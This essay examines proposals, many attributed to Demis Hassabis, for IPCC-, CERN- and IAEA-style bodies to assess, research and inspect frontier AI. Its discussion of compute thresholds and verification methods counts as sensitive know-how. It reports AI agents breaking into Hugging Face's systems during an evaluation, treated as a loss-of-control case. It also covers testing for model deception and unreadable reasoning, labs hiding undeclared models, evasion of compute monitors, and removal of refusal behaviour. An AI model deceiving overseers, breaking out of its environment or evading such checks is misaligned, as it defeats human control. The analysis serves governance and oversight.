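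At the press conference, a reporter from AFP said that the IPCC had also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, but that this hadn't worked and many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the panel is only one part of the process, and that scientists can argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. That is true, but it leaves the policy work at the UN to a two-day annual meeting.

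An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. The co-chairs answered that making recommendations was not their job, and Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. Thirteen days later, Hassabis published his own plan for testing models before release.

### What the companies keep to themselves

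Ho and colleagues feared in 2023 that a panel would find too little science to assess. The Preliminary Report has 386 references, far fewer than an IPCC assessment but enough to assess. A bigger problem now is that some of the most important evidence belongs to the companies the panel is writing about.

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies, but nobody outside an AI lab can test an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. The companies also design most of the safety tests and set their own thresholds for holding a model back, with no outside verification. To describe the companies' policies on holding back models, the panel had to cite frameworks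 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published themselves.

Copying the IPCC's rules would not do much to help an AI panel get confidential results from companies. The IPCC lets its authors use unpublished material if they can justify it, but reviewers must be able to see that material. An AI company that gave the panel confidential results would have to show them to many reviewers from different countries, possibly including people with ties to its competitors. Most companies would refuse, and they would be right to do so if the results described how to make a weapon or break into a network.

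Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the Safety Report. Reviewers from a lab can correct mistakes about their own models, but they have no obligation to mention a worrying result that the authors don't know about. Ressa suggested giving independent evaluators and official statisticians access to company data in a way that protects privacy. The panel could then assess their published findings without handling the raw data. But someone would first have to persuade or compel the companies to grant that access, and the General Assembly gave the panel no power to do so.

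### Whether a panel can keep up

The main objection to an IPCC for AI is that careful consensus takes years, while the technology changes every month. The panel itself cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The sixth IPCC cycle lasted 93 months. Even at the slower rate, that is 13 doublings, so systems at the end of the cycle would handle tasks more than 8,000 times as long as systems at the beginning could. An IPCC-length cycle would be useless for this purpose even if the trend did not continue that far.

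An annual report does much better but still falls behind, because at the same rates task length would grow three- to eightfold in a year. When Ressa presented the Preliminary Report, she acknowledged that its data ran only to May, which by July 1 already felt like a while ago.

One reply is that most of the IPCC's delay comes from review and approval, which an AI panel can shorten or drop. Ressa said the UN panel's members wrote the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half. The IPCC's two main rounds of review alone normally take at least 16 weeks. Reviewers also catch mistakes in those rounds, and the UN panel gave up some of that protection to work faster.

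Another reply is that a panel can publish updates between its main reports. The best test of this so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief about the incident on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

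The panel produced the brief very quickly by the IPCC's standards. It came too late to help anyone contain the break-in, but that is not a scientific panel's job. The speed had drawbacks, because the panel released the brief as an advance, unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Governments should probably treat a brief as an informed early judgement that the annual report may revise.

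How quickly the panel's findings go out of date also depends on what it tracks. Benchmark scores are outdated within months, but other findings last longer. In July the panel wrote that nobody had a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and the September brief strengthened that finding. A body that tests individual models has to move faster than a panel that explains what such tests can and can't establish, which is why Hassabis's later plan provides for quarterly updates to its tests.

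So slowness is a decisive objection to copying the IPCC's procedure but a fairly weak one to the panels that exist. Requiring consensus also causes a problem that faster publication does not fix. Ressa called the Preliminary Report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. Evidence of a danger that has not yet happened tends to come last. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma, in which governments either act early without evidence or wait for it and risk acting too late.

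The AI panels could borrow more from the IPCC here. The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister can't tell from "may" whether the members meant one chance in a hundred or one in three, or whether they disagreed. A fixed scale of likelihood, with the minority's estimate next to the majority's, would be more useful than a sentence that all 40 members can accept. Many members might say that the evidence doesn't support any number, and Hassabis himself declines to put a probability on losing control of AI. But the IPCC's vocabulary also has terms for low confidence, and using them would show which warnings the panel is less sure of.

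### How much of Hassabis's proposal exists

If Hassabis's 2023 proposal is read as a call for scientific assessment, most of it now exists. One international panel reports to every government, a second project concentrates on safety, and both have kept up with events better than the IPCC's record would suggest. Ho and colleagues also worried that broad representation would make agreement difficult. Ressa, a co-chair, said that differences between nations were not the hardest part, though her role gives her good reason to say so.

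The existing panel is less secure than the IPCC. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in its session beginning in September 2027, and the American government opposed the appointment of the panel's members. The panel's knowledge of frontier models depends on what the developers disclose. It has not settled which safety checks are necessary, and Hassabis expects leading scientists to disagree on that question. It cannot tell governments which checks to require, because it is not allowed to make recommendations.

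Hassabis's part in creating these bodies was probably small. The United Nations Information Center, Washington D.C., says the UN panel resulted directly from a recommendation by the Secretary-General's high-level advisory body on AI. Hassabis has a slightly better claim to credit for the Safety Report because he may have helped bring about the summit that commissioned it, but suggesting an international discussion is a much smaller contribution than designing the resulting report.

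## A joint research effort modelled on CERN

An international laboratory like CERN could do its own research, whereas a scientific panel can only assess research done by others. Hassabis has returned to this model repeatedly since 2023, but he has used the name for two very different projects. A CERN for AI safety would study how to control AI systems while companies continued to build them, and it would mainly need access to their models. A CERN for AGI would build the technology itself, which would require companies to stop competing to build it first and governments to share a technology they might prefer to keep to themselves.

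### How CERN works

After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments for a shared physics laboratory, because accelerators cost more than any one European country could afford and physicists were leaving for the United States. CERN opened in 1954 and now has more than 20 member states, all European except Israel.

CERN's founding treaty makes it an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, argues in an essay on applying the model to AI that this status makes CERN better insulated from political pressure than any national laboratory, because it brings legal immunities and direct government funding. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has only one vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Members pay roughly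 in proportion to their national income, so Germany contributes far more than Bulgaria but has the same vote. The annual budget is somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs.

Much of that money pays for machines that scientists from many countries share. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, over about a decade. Most physicists who use the machines work for institutions elsewhere.

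The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. These rules make cooperation much easier, because a government has little reason to steal results it will be able to read anyway. Discoveries such as the Higgs boson also have no direct commercial or military use. Politics still affects CERN, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

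### What Hassabis wanted the laboratory to do

In October 2023 Hassabis asked for a CERN for AI safety, which would do international research. He added that none of the institutions people were comparing to AI regulation was directly applicable, though all had lessons to offer. By the following year he wanted the scientists to work on AGI itself, with safety as the reason. A listener's notes, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, paraphrase him as still thinking that a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. This resembles his early hope of gathering the best developers into a single team, which Musk spoiled by founding OpenAI.

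*AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, April 2025) reported that Hassabis was calling for both an international AGI research hub like CERN and an oversight body like the IAEA. Ibon does not quote him on this or say when or where he made the call. The article cites his interview with Perrigo that month, but he names neither institution in the published version, which Time condensed. He said there that the question of standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps to AGI kept him awake. The pairing is plausible, since he had mentioned both models in 2023, but Ibon's summary is weak evidence for the details.

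The two institutions belong together because a joint laboratory can't end a race unless somebody can find the labs outside it and stop them. Suppose five leading labs merge their AGI work and agree to take it slowly, while a sixth lab, half a year behind, stays out. Within months the sixth lab is ahead, and the five have to speed up or let it finish first. Others have drawn similar conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found several proposals that combine functions of CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and other institutions.

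Hassabis gave his best-known statement on the subject at Davos in January 2026. He told Emily Chang that he would probably support a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies joined. He then described the international CERN he sometimes talks about, where the best minds would collaborate and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*). Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with the technologists to decide what people want from AI.

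During a pause nobody would build bigger models, but a CERN for AGI would keep building them, jointly and more carefully. Someone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build at all could therefore support a pause and oppose the laboratory. Hassabis wants AGI, and he seems to see a pause mainly as a chance to change who builds it and how fast.

Robert Wright, whose newsletter reported the exchange, noted that AI safety advocates had applauded Hassabis online for an answer that was easy to give, because nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis more or less conceded this, saying that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". His answer therefore committed him to nothing in practice, but it still has some value. The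 head of a frontier lab said in public that his rivals were the obstacle and that he had no objection to pausing as such, so he would find it awkward to refuse if a government ever offered to get his rivals to agree.

His condition also weakened as he spoke, from everyone joining a pause to everyone accepting minimum standards, which is much less to ask of China or a competitor.

Hassabis gave the longest description of his ideal in a spring 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. The best scientists would have collaborated in a "CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. He thought this might have taken a decade or even two longer. In the meantime, researchers could have used the same algorithms to build specialised systems like AlphaFold and search for cures, materials and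 energy sources, so people would not have had to wait for AGI to see benefits.

By then he was saying the plan hadn't happened. Language turned out to be a much easier problem than he and others had expected, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the labs became locked into what he called a "ferocious commercial pressure race". The rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure.

Hassabis told Abram that the race also had advantages. He said that progress is faster, that society adjusts in steps because the public can use systems perhaps only three to six months behind those in the labs, and that millions of users find more flaws than any in-house testing does. His own ideal, in which researchers keep a system in the laboratory until they understand it, would give up the testing he considers most thorough. The researchers could release weaker versions along the way, but a public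 laboratory that did this would begin to look like an AI company.

In the interview, he actually made a more modest request, for the leading labs to cooperate on safety with academics and with the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Given one wish for AI safety in the Stebbings interview the same spring, he chose a body like the IAEA. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other top labs, but declined to be specific. He mentioned a facility like CERN again in the Stanford talk published in June. In July, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he proposed that the companies share new models with a standards body before launch and slow down together if it found major risks.

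His statements imply different roles for the companies:

| Date | Task of the joint effort | What the companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Safety research | Go on building models |
| 2024 | The last few years of the AGI project | Presumably pool their work on AGI |
| April 2025 (second-hand) | AGI research | Come under a separate monitor |
| January 2026 | The final steps to AGI | Pause if everyone did, then collaborate |
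| Spring 2026 | The whole path to AGI, but more slowly | Leave AGI to the joint effort, perhaps building specialised systems |

Only the 2023 version of the proposal would clearly operate alongside the companies' work, and it is the only one that governments have begun to approximate. By mid-2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Canada had each set up an AI safety institute, and the institutes had started to sign cooperation agreements. Each institute belongs to one government, however, whereas CERN's members jointly pay for one set of machines.

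### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has worked out a design in some detail. In the blueprint, Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the laboratory's mission is to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to speed up useful applications. It would have four kinds of programme:

- **Foundational research**, such as finding out how a model arrives at its answers, or designing systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. This would get at least 25% of the money and computing power, so that quick wins elsewhere didn't crowd it out.
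- **Scaling**, which includes training large general-purpose models.
- **Applications**, from cybersecurity to managing power grids.
- **Hardware**, including tamper-resistant features that could help to verify how people use AI chips.

The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. The members would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, and two expert boards would oversee the mission and decisions to scale up or deploy systems. The Centre recommends making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that already exists in EU law. This would avoid the need for a new treaty and let the laboratory hire people more freely than most European institutions can.

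The Centre puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is at least €10 billion a year, several times CERN's budget. The EU, the members and private partners would pay most of it. The laboratory would also earn money from licences and from renting out computing capacity.

The Centre's research structure is modelled more on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet, than on CERN. Programme directors with a lot of freedom would fund outside teams for a fixed number of years. Work that needed secrecy or a permanent team would go to a second track of in-house groups. The Centre would set security rules separately for each programme. Lower-tier research would usually involve universities and companies across Europe, while upper-tier research with dangerous uses would almost always stay in-house, with very little outside collaboration.

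The Centre's plan for a research institution looks reasonable, but it would serve a different purpose from the one Hassabis had in mind. The Centre wants Europe to catch up economically and to have a laboratory that could one day work on the most advanced AI systems. Hassabis wanted to remove competition from the last steps to AGI. A well-funded European laboratory would add another competitor, though a more careful one. It might still help by showing that trustworthy systems can also be capable, since rivals could then copy its methods without falling behind.

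### A single developer among allies

In the other main design, a joint project builds frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a project, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, as one of four institutions. The others are national regulation, an inspectorate, and an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

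This is closer to Hassabis's ideal, because the companies would be inside the project. The project could presumably use their data centres and engineers, so taxpayers would not have to pay for more. Limiting membership to allies would also make secrets easier to keep than in a laboratory open to every country. But China would be outside, and Hassabis had said at Davos that even a pause by the whole West would be no use. The project could slow down safely only if the inspectorate and the treaty also held China back, or if the allies had a large enough lead.

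Some people would favour a central project even if there were no race. Chatham House cites Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, who argues that an international institution could do AI research more safely in a controlled, centralised environment without a profit motive. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist, argues more narrowly for a CERN that would take safety research beyond what any one company or country could manage.

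### Military and commercial value

CERN's founders chose a science that governments could share at little risk, and excluded military work by treaty. AI's value to armies and companies makes that hard to repeat. A model that plans well or finds flaws in software can do so for a hospital or an army, so members could not separate civilian research from military research at the start. They could promise not to use the results for war, but a similar promise that Google made to DeepMind in 2014 didn't last. Chatham House observes that most of the leading labs are in the United States and China, and that founding an international body is arguably harder now than it was just after the Second World War.

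*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the best reply, citing the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods of measuring underground nuclear explosions. They wanted to check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. An international network of more than 330 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions came later.

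These cases show that enemies can do demanding technical work together when each side gains from the other having the result. However, they cooperated on how to measure bombs and continued to design the bombs separately. The paper uses the precedent to argue for international work on verification technology, in which Britain, France and the United States already have expertise. One example is CompCert, a French compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) with a mathematical proof of its correctness. If verification leaves an adversary's AI system with fewer flaws, that system is less likely to cause an accident that hurts everyone. The precedent is therefore good evidence for a joint safety laboratory but rather poor evidence for a joint AGI project.

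Even safety research has commercial value, because an AI agent that reliably follows instructions is a better product as well as a safer one. Companies may therefore hold back some of the most useful results, and a joint laboratory would have to decide whether to give its own results to everyone at once.

### Secrecy and openness

CERN can publish everything because its results are harmless. If an AGI laboratory published its model's weights, anyone with enough computers could run the model, including the malicious individuals and rogue nations that Hassabis worries about. Keeping the weights secret would remove much of what makes CERN attractive to scientists and smaller countries, since visiting researchers could not freely take their results home.

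The Centre for Future Generations answers this with its security tiers. These should work for research whose dangers are obvious in advance, such as using AI to attack computer networks, but they work less well for research that becomes dangerous later. For example, if researchers developed a method for finding the part of a model that makes it refuse to help with a weapon, someone else could use it to remove that part. The laboratory would need to be able to move a programme into the upper tier halfway through, when some outside partners already knew the important results.

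A safety laboratory would face fewer difficulties, but visiting researchers could still copy the companies' models, a problem Ho and colleagues raised. If the laboratory mostly did research that doesn't need the newest models, its researchers would probably still learn a good deal, though they could miss problems that appear only in more capable models.

### Concentration of power

If one project builds AGI, whoever controls that project may gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. Competing companies at least limit one another, and a critic of one can work for another. With a single developer, a mistaken belief about safety could also spread through the only team able to correct it.

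Chatham House suggests that CERN's rules could help here, because a council in which every country has one vote keeps any single government from dominating, and a varied membership is harder for an industry to capture. A council of governments would also be more accountable than the arrangements for controlling AGI that DeepMind once negotiated with Google.

But equal votes have worked at CERN partly because its work has little bearing on national security. In a joint AGI project, the United States would probably supply most of the chips and many of the researchers. It would be unlikely to let a majority of smaller countries decide when to switch the system on or who could use it. If votes were weighted by contribution, the other members would be helping to fund a project that the United States controlled. A member that lost an important vote could also leave with much of what it had learned,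 and the council would have no way to take that knowledge back.

A safety laboratory that published its tests would concentrate much less power, since it would not own the most capable models. It would depend on the companies for access and perhaps for staff, so it would need some protection against them.

### Companies that outspend any public laboratory

A week before the Centre published its blueprint, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, around seven times what the European laboratory would cost in a year. The EU's existing AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics access to computing power, are smaller still. Each can invest at most €400 million in computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips, at a time when OpenAI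 was building clusters of more than 100,000.

The Centre replies that success doesn't depend only on money. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively few resources, had just produced a very successful model, which the Centre took as a sign that new training methods could matter more than scale. Its proposed budget would also go further than those comparisons suggest. At the AI Factories' prices, 100,000 chips would cost about €8 billion, roughly a quarter of the laboratory's money for the first three years. A public laboratory might therefore have reached the scale of a leading company in early 2025. Keeping up would be harder, because the companies keep adding chips and can use the same training methods on a larger scale.

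A joint AI laboratory could start work sooner than CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which took about a decade to build, because a data centre can open with some of its chips and add more later. The laboratory would still have to obtain the chips, which were in short supply when Chatham House wrote its essay. And if AGI arrives as soon as Hassabis thinks it may, even a few years of negotiations would use up most of the time in which a joint project could be useful.

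A project that included the companies would not have to outspend them, since it would use their equipment, but getting them to join would be difficult. The leading company would give up more by joining than one that was behind, so a government would have to offer it a great deal of money or threaten it with legislation.

A safety laboratory can manage on a smaller budget as long as it can study the companies' models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised to open theirs to selected researchers, but Chatham House questions how much these voluntary promises mean without legal requirements. Even if companies publish their internal safety concerns, outsiders learn of them late, and good researchers may not want to work at a laboratory that is always behind. Chatham House points to aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety rules. Similar rules for AI would give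 a safety laboratory something to study, provided that someone could check whether the companies were sharing everything the rules required.

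## An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

A safety laboratory needs someone to check what companies share with it, and a joint AGI project needs someone to find the labs that stay outside. The IAEA does similar checks for nuclear energy, and Hassabis chose a body like it when the podcaster Harry Stebbings offered him one wish for AI safety in April 2026. But the body he described would test AI models, while the IAEA's inspectors mostly check that countries have declared all their nuclear material. An AI agency would probably have to do both, because testing one model doesn't show that the lab has no others.

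### How IAEA safeguards work

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Most of its authority to inspect comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all its other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Going by the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the procedure runs like this:

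1. **The state declares what it has.** It reports its stock of nuclear material, any imports, exports and other changes, and the design of its facilities.
2. **Inspectors check the declaration.** The IAEA compares this to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's books with the state's reports, then make sure the material is really there by counting, weighing and sampling it. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
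3. **The agency's staff reach a conclusion about each state every year.** They also use satellite images, trade data and scientific papers.
4. **The Board of Governors judges compliance.** The Director General reports possible breaches to this board of 35 countries.
5. **The Board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council,** which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA's safeguards operation is small for what it does. In 2023 the agency had about 275 inspectors, carried out 3,136 field checks, and spent roughly €190 million on safeguards.

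Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope used in uranium bombs) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

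How often inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Making bomb components takes perhaps 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, but 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. The agency therefore aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that the amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium the agency treats as significant should be about eight times smaller, which would lower the threshold for plutonium to one kilogram.

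The system's best-known failure was in Iraq. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated almost entirely on material that states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave them much wider powers, and they uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme, part of which Iraq had hidden inside its declared nuclear programme. The earlier inspectors had also given plenty of warning, since the standard agreement entitles a state to at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and in many cases a week (Nuclear Policy 101, 2025).

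The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including the manufacture of sensitive equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take dust samples outside declared locations, since traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal work the state didn't report. But the Protocol is voluntary, and by June 2025, according to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force.

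Detecting a breach doesn't necessarily stop it. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration and concluded that it was hiding plutonium. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A state can also keep inspectors out. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let them return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

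### What Hassabis asked for in April 2026

20VC released the Stebbings interview, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), on April 7, according to its episode page. In Versolexis' transcript, Hassabis asks for "some kind of international body, maybe similar to the atomic agency". National AI safety institutes would feed into it and do the technical work of auditing models. Governments would have the final say, and researchers would help decide which traits and capabilities to test for. He also wants academics and civil society involved so that the public can trust the results.

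He named two properties that such tests should look for:

- **Deception.** He wanted benchmarks that would show whether a model is capable of deceiving people.
- **Output that people can't read.** Models produce text in small units called tokens, and many work through a problem in writing before they answer. Hassabis thought it would be a new vulnerability if they began to write in a machine language that nobody understood.

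The second property is probably easier to test for, because an examiner can see whether a model's working is in English. But it is less informative, since a model can write readable text that leaves out its real reasons. The two tests would therefore work best together.

A model that passed would get a certificate, which Hassabis compared to a "kitemark", the British quality mark for products. Companies and consumers could then build on the model knowing it had certain safeguards.

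The body Hassabis described in the interview would certify models. He said nothing about inspecting states, visiting data centres or punishing anyone who refused to take part. This makes it quite unlike the IAEA, and more modest than OpenAI's 2023 call for an authority that would inspect systems and track compute. The omission is weak evidence of his views, because he gave only a few sentences in answer to a question about a magic wand, and joked afterwards that he might have used it on the wrong thing. He may also have had a separate monitor in mind, as in the second-hand 2025 report that he wanted both a CERN and an IAEA for AGI.

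A lab could train two models, submit the well-behaved one for a certificate, and use the other privately to speed up its own research. The examiners could do their job perfectly and never learn that the other model existed. IAEA inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared work in much the same way. The IAEA now checks whether a declaration is complete as well as whether it is correct, and an AI agency would need some way to do the same.

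### What inspectors would count

Under most proposals, inspectors would count compute, measured in arithmetic operations, because they can find the data centres that a frontier training run needs. Counting models would not work, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the level that had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny. To see what this means in chips, suppose a developer wants to finish such a run in 90 days, on chips that each deliver about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. ("Useful" leaves out the time that chips spend waiting for data.) The number of chips is

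chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations during the run, and the developer needs roughly 32,000 chips. That is a large industrial site, and about as hard to hide as one. But the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Scenario | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 32,000 |
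| Chips twice as fast | 16,000 |
| A run of one year instead of 90 days | 7,900 |
| A training method that gets the same result from a tenth of the operations | 3,200 |
| All three changes together | 400 |

An inspectorate that could reliably find 32,000 chips might easily miss 400. It could also miss a run that used more chips and finished sooner. With 100,000 chips, the original run would take only 29 days, so inspectors who came once a month, as often as the IAEA aims to account for fresh plutonium, could miss it entirely.

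More efficient training also brings back the problem with OpenAI's 2023 proposal, that an agency has to keep lowering its threshold to catch equally capable models. Belfield says that governments intend the threshold to rise instead, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Hassabis worries about two dangers that require opposite changes to the threshold. One is that a country will get far ahead of the others, in which case only the newest and largest runs matter and the threshold can rise with them. The other is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model remains just as dangerous after better ones come out, so the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

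Thresholds are easier to maintain for nuclear inspectors, who may disagree about whether 8 kg is the right figure for plutonium but don't have to lower it every year.

The newest training runs, at least, should stay visible for some time. Belfield cites projections that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He also proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry, with random audits to check that chips are where their owners say. The registry would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and missing chips would be a clue to a hidden data centre.

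But a chip count only gives an upper limit on what someone could have trained. The same 32,000 chips might have been used to answer customers' questions during those 90 days. Inspectors would also have to find out how the chips were used, preferably without seeing the company's secrets.

### Verification methods, tested and untested

The most thorough plan for this comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute that draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews. They separate checking the uses of compute that a country declares from making sure there are no others, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They then describe six ways to collect evidence, each largely independent of the rest:

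- security features inside AI chips, which could keep a record of what the chips did
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The last three could start soonest, since they need little new technology and governments have used them before. How well they would work is unclear, because a state determined to cheat would use only a few loyal people. The technical methods don't rely on anyone's conscience, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, but an inspector might have to trust a chip from the other side's supplier. The paper outlines a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, though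 most of the answers are still designs.

Since then, researchers have shown that part of the sensor method works on a small scale. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't simply falsify its readings, as it could the chip's own reports.

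Their software learned to recognise training from examples, so a new way of disguising it might go undetected. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only the work that the operator had declared and flagging anything that looked different. The test flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which the chip was secretly training a small model. But if the operator slips some training into the original recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later.

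Both experiments used a single chip, far fewer than a data centre holds. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each of 32,000 chips had its own monitor with that same rate, inspectors would get about 3,600 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a real cluster whose operator is trying to evade detection.

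Physical checks on the building are simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible and achievable in less than two years. Data centres already have fences and cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by agreeing to continuous monitoring under START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors could also install their own cameras indoors. These measures would mainly show that nobody was adding, removing or altering chips, which would help keep the chip count accurate but would not reveal what the chips were computing.

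*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. Its members would accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. The treaty's technical body could also slow the connections between chips, so that they could still run existing models but could not easily train a large new one together. The draft cites American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a federal inspector present, to answer the objection that no government could keep inspectors in private buildings all day. That is a fair precedent for a government inspecting its own companies, but weaker evidence that the United States would let Chinese inspectors into a Google data centre.

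### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

The most obvious difference is that AI models can be copied. If a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium, an inspector with good accounts can notice that its stores are 8 kg short, but a spy who copies a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors can get around this for training by counting chips, but running a stolen or openly published model takes far fewer chips than training it did. In the April interview, Hassabis said that open models usually need about six months to catch up with the ideas at the frontier. If so, an agency that inspected only the leading labs would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about half a year. That could be long enough to fix vulnerable software, though probably not to prepare for a new biological threat. A longer delay would require rules for developers of open models too.

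Private companies' lead in AI is less of a problem for this model than it seems. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and each state is responsible for all the nuclear material on its territory, whoever runs the plant. A government could be responsible for its AI labs in the same way. There are also few companies to oversee. Belfield thinks that governing frontier AI means dealing with the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

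Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals like those a power meter records to recover a model's design and even its weights, so a company would be right to ask what else the inspectors' equipment could pick up. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices thoroughly and limit what they can do.

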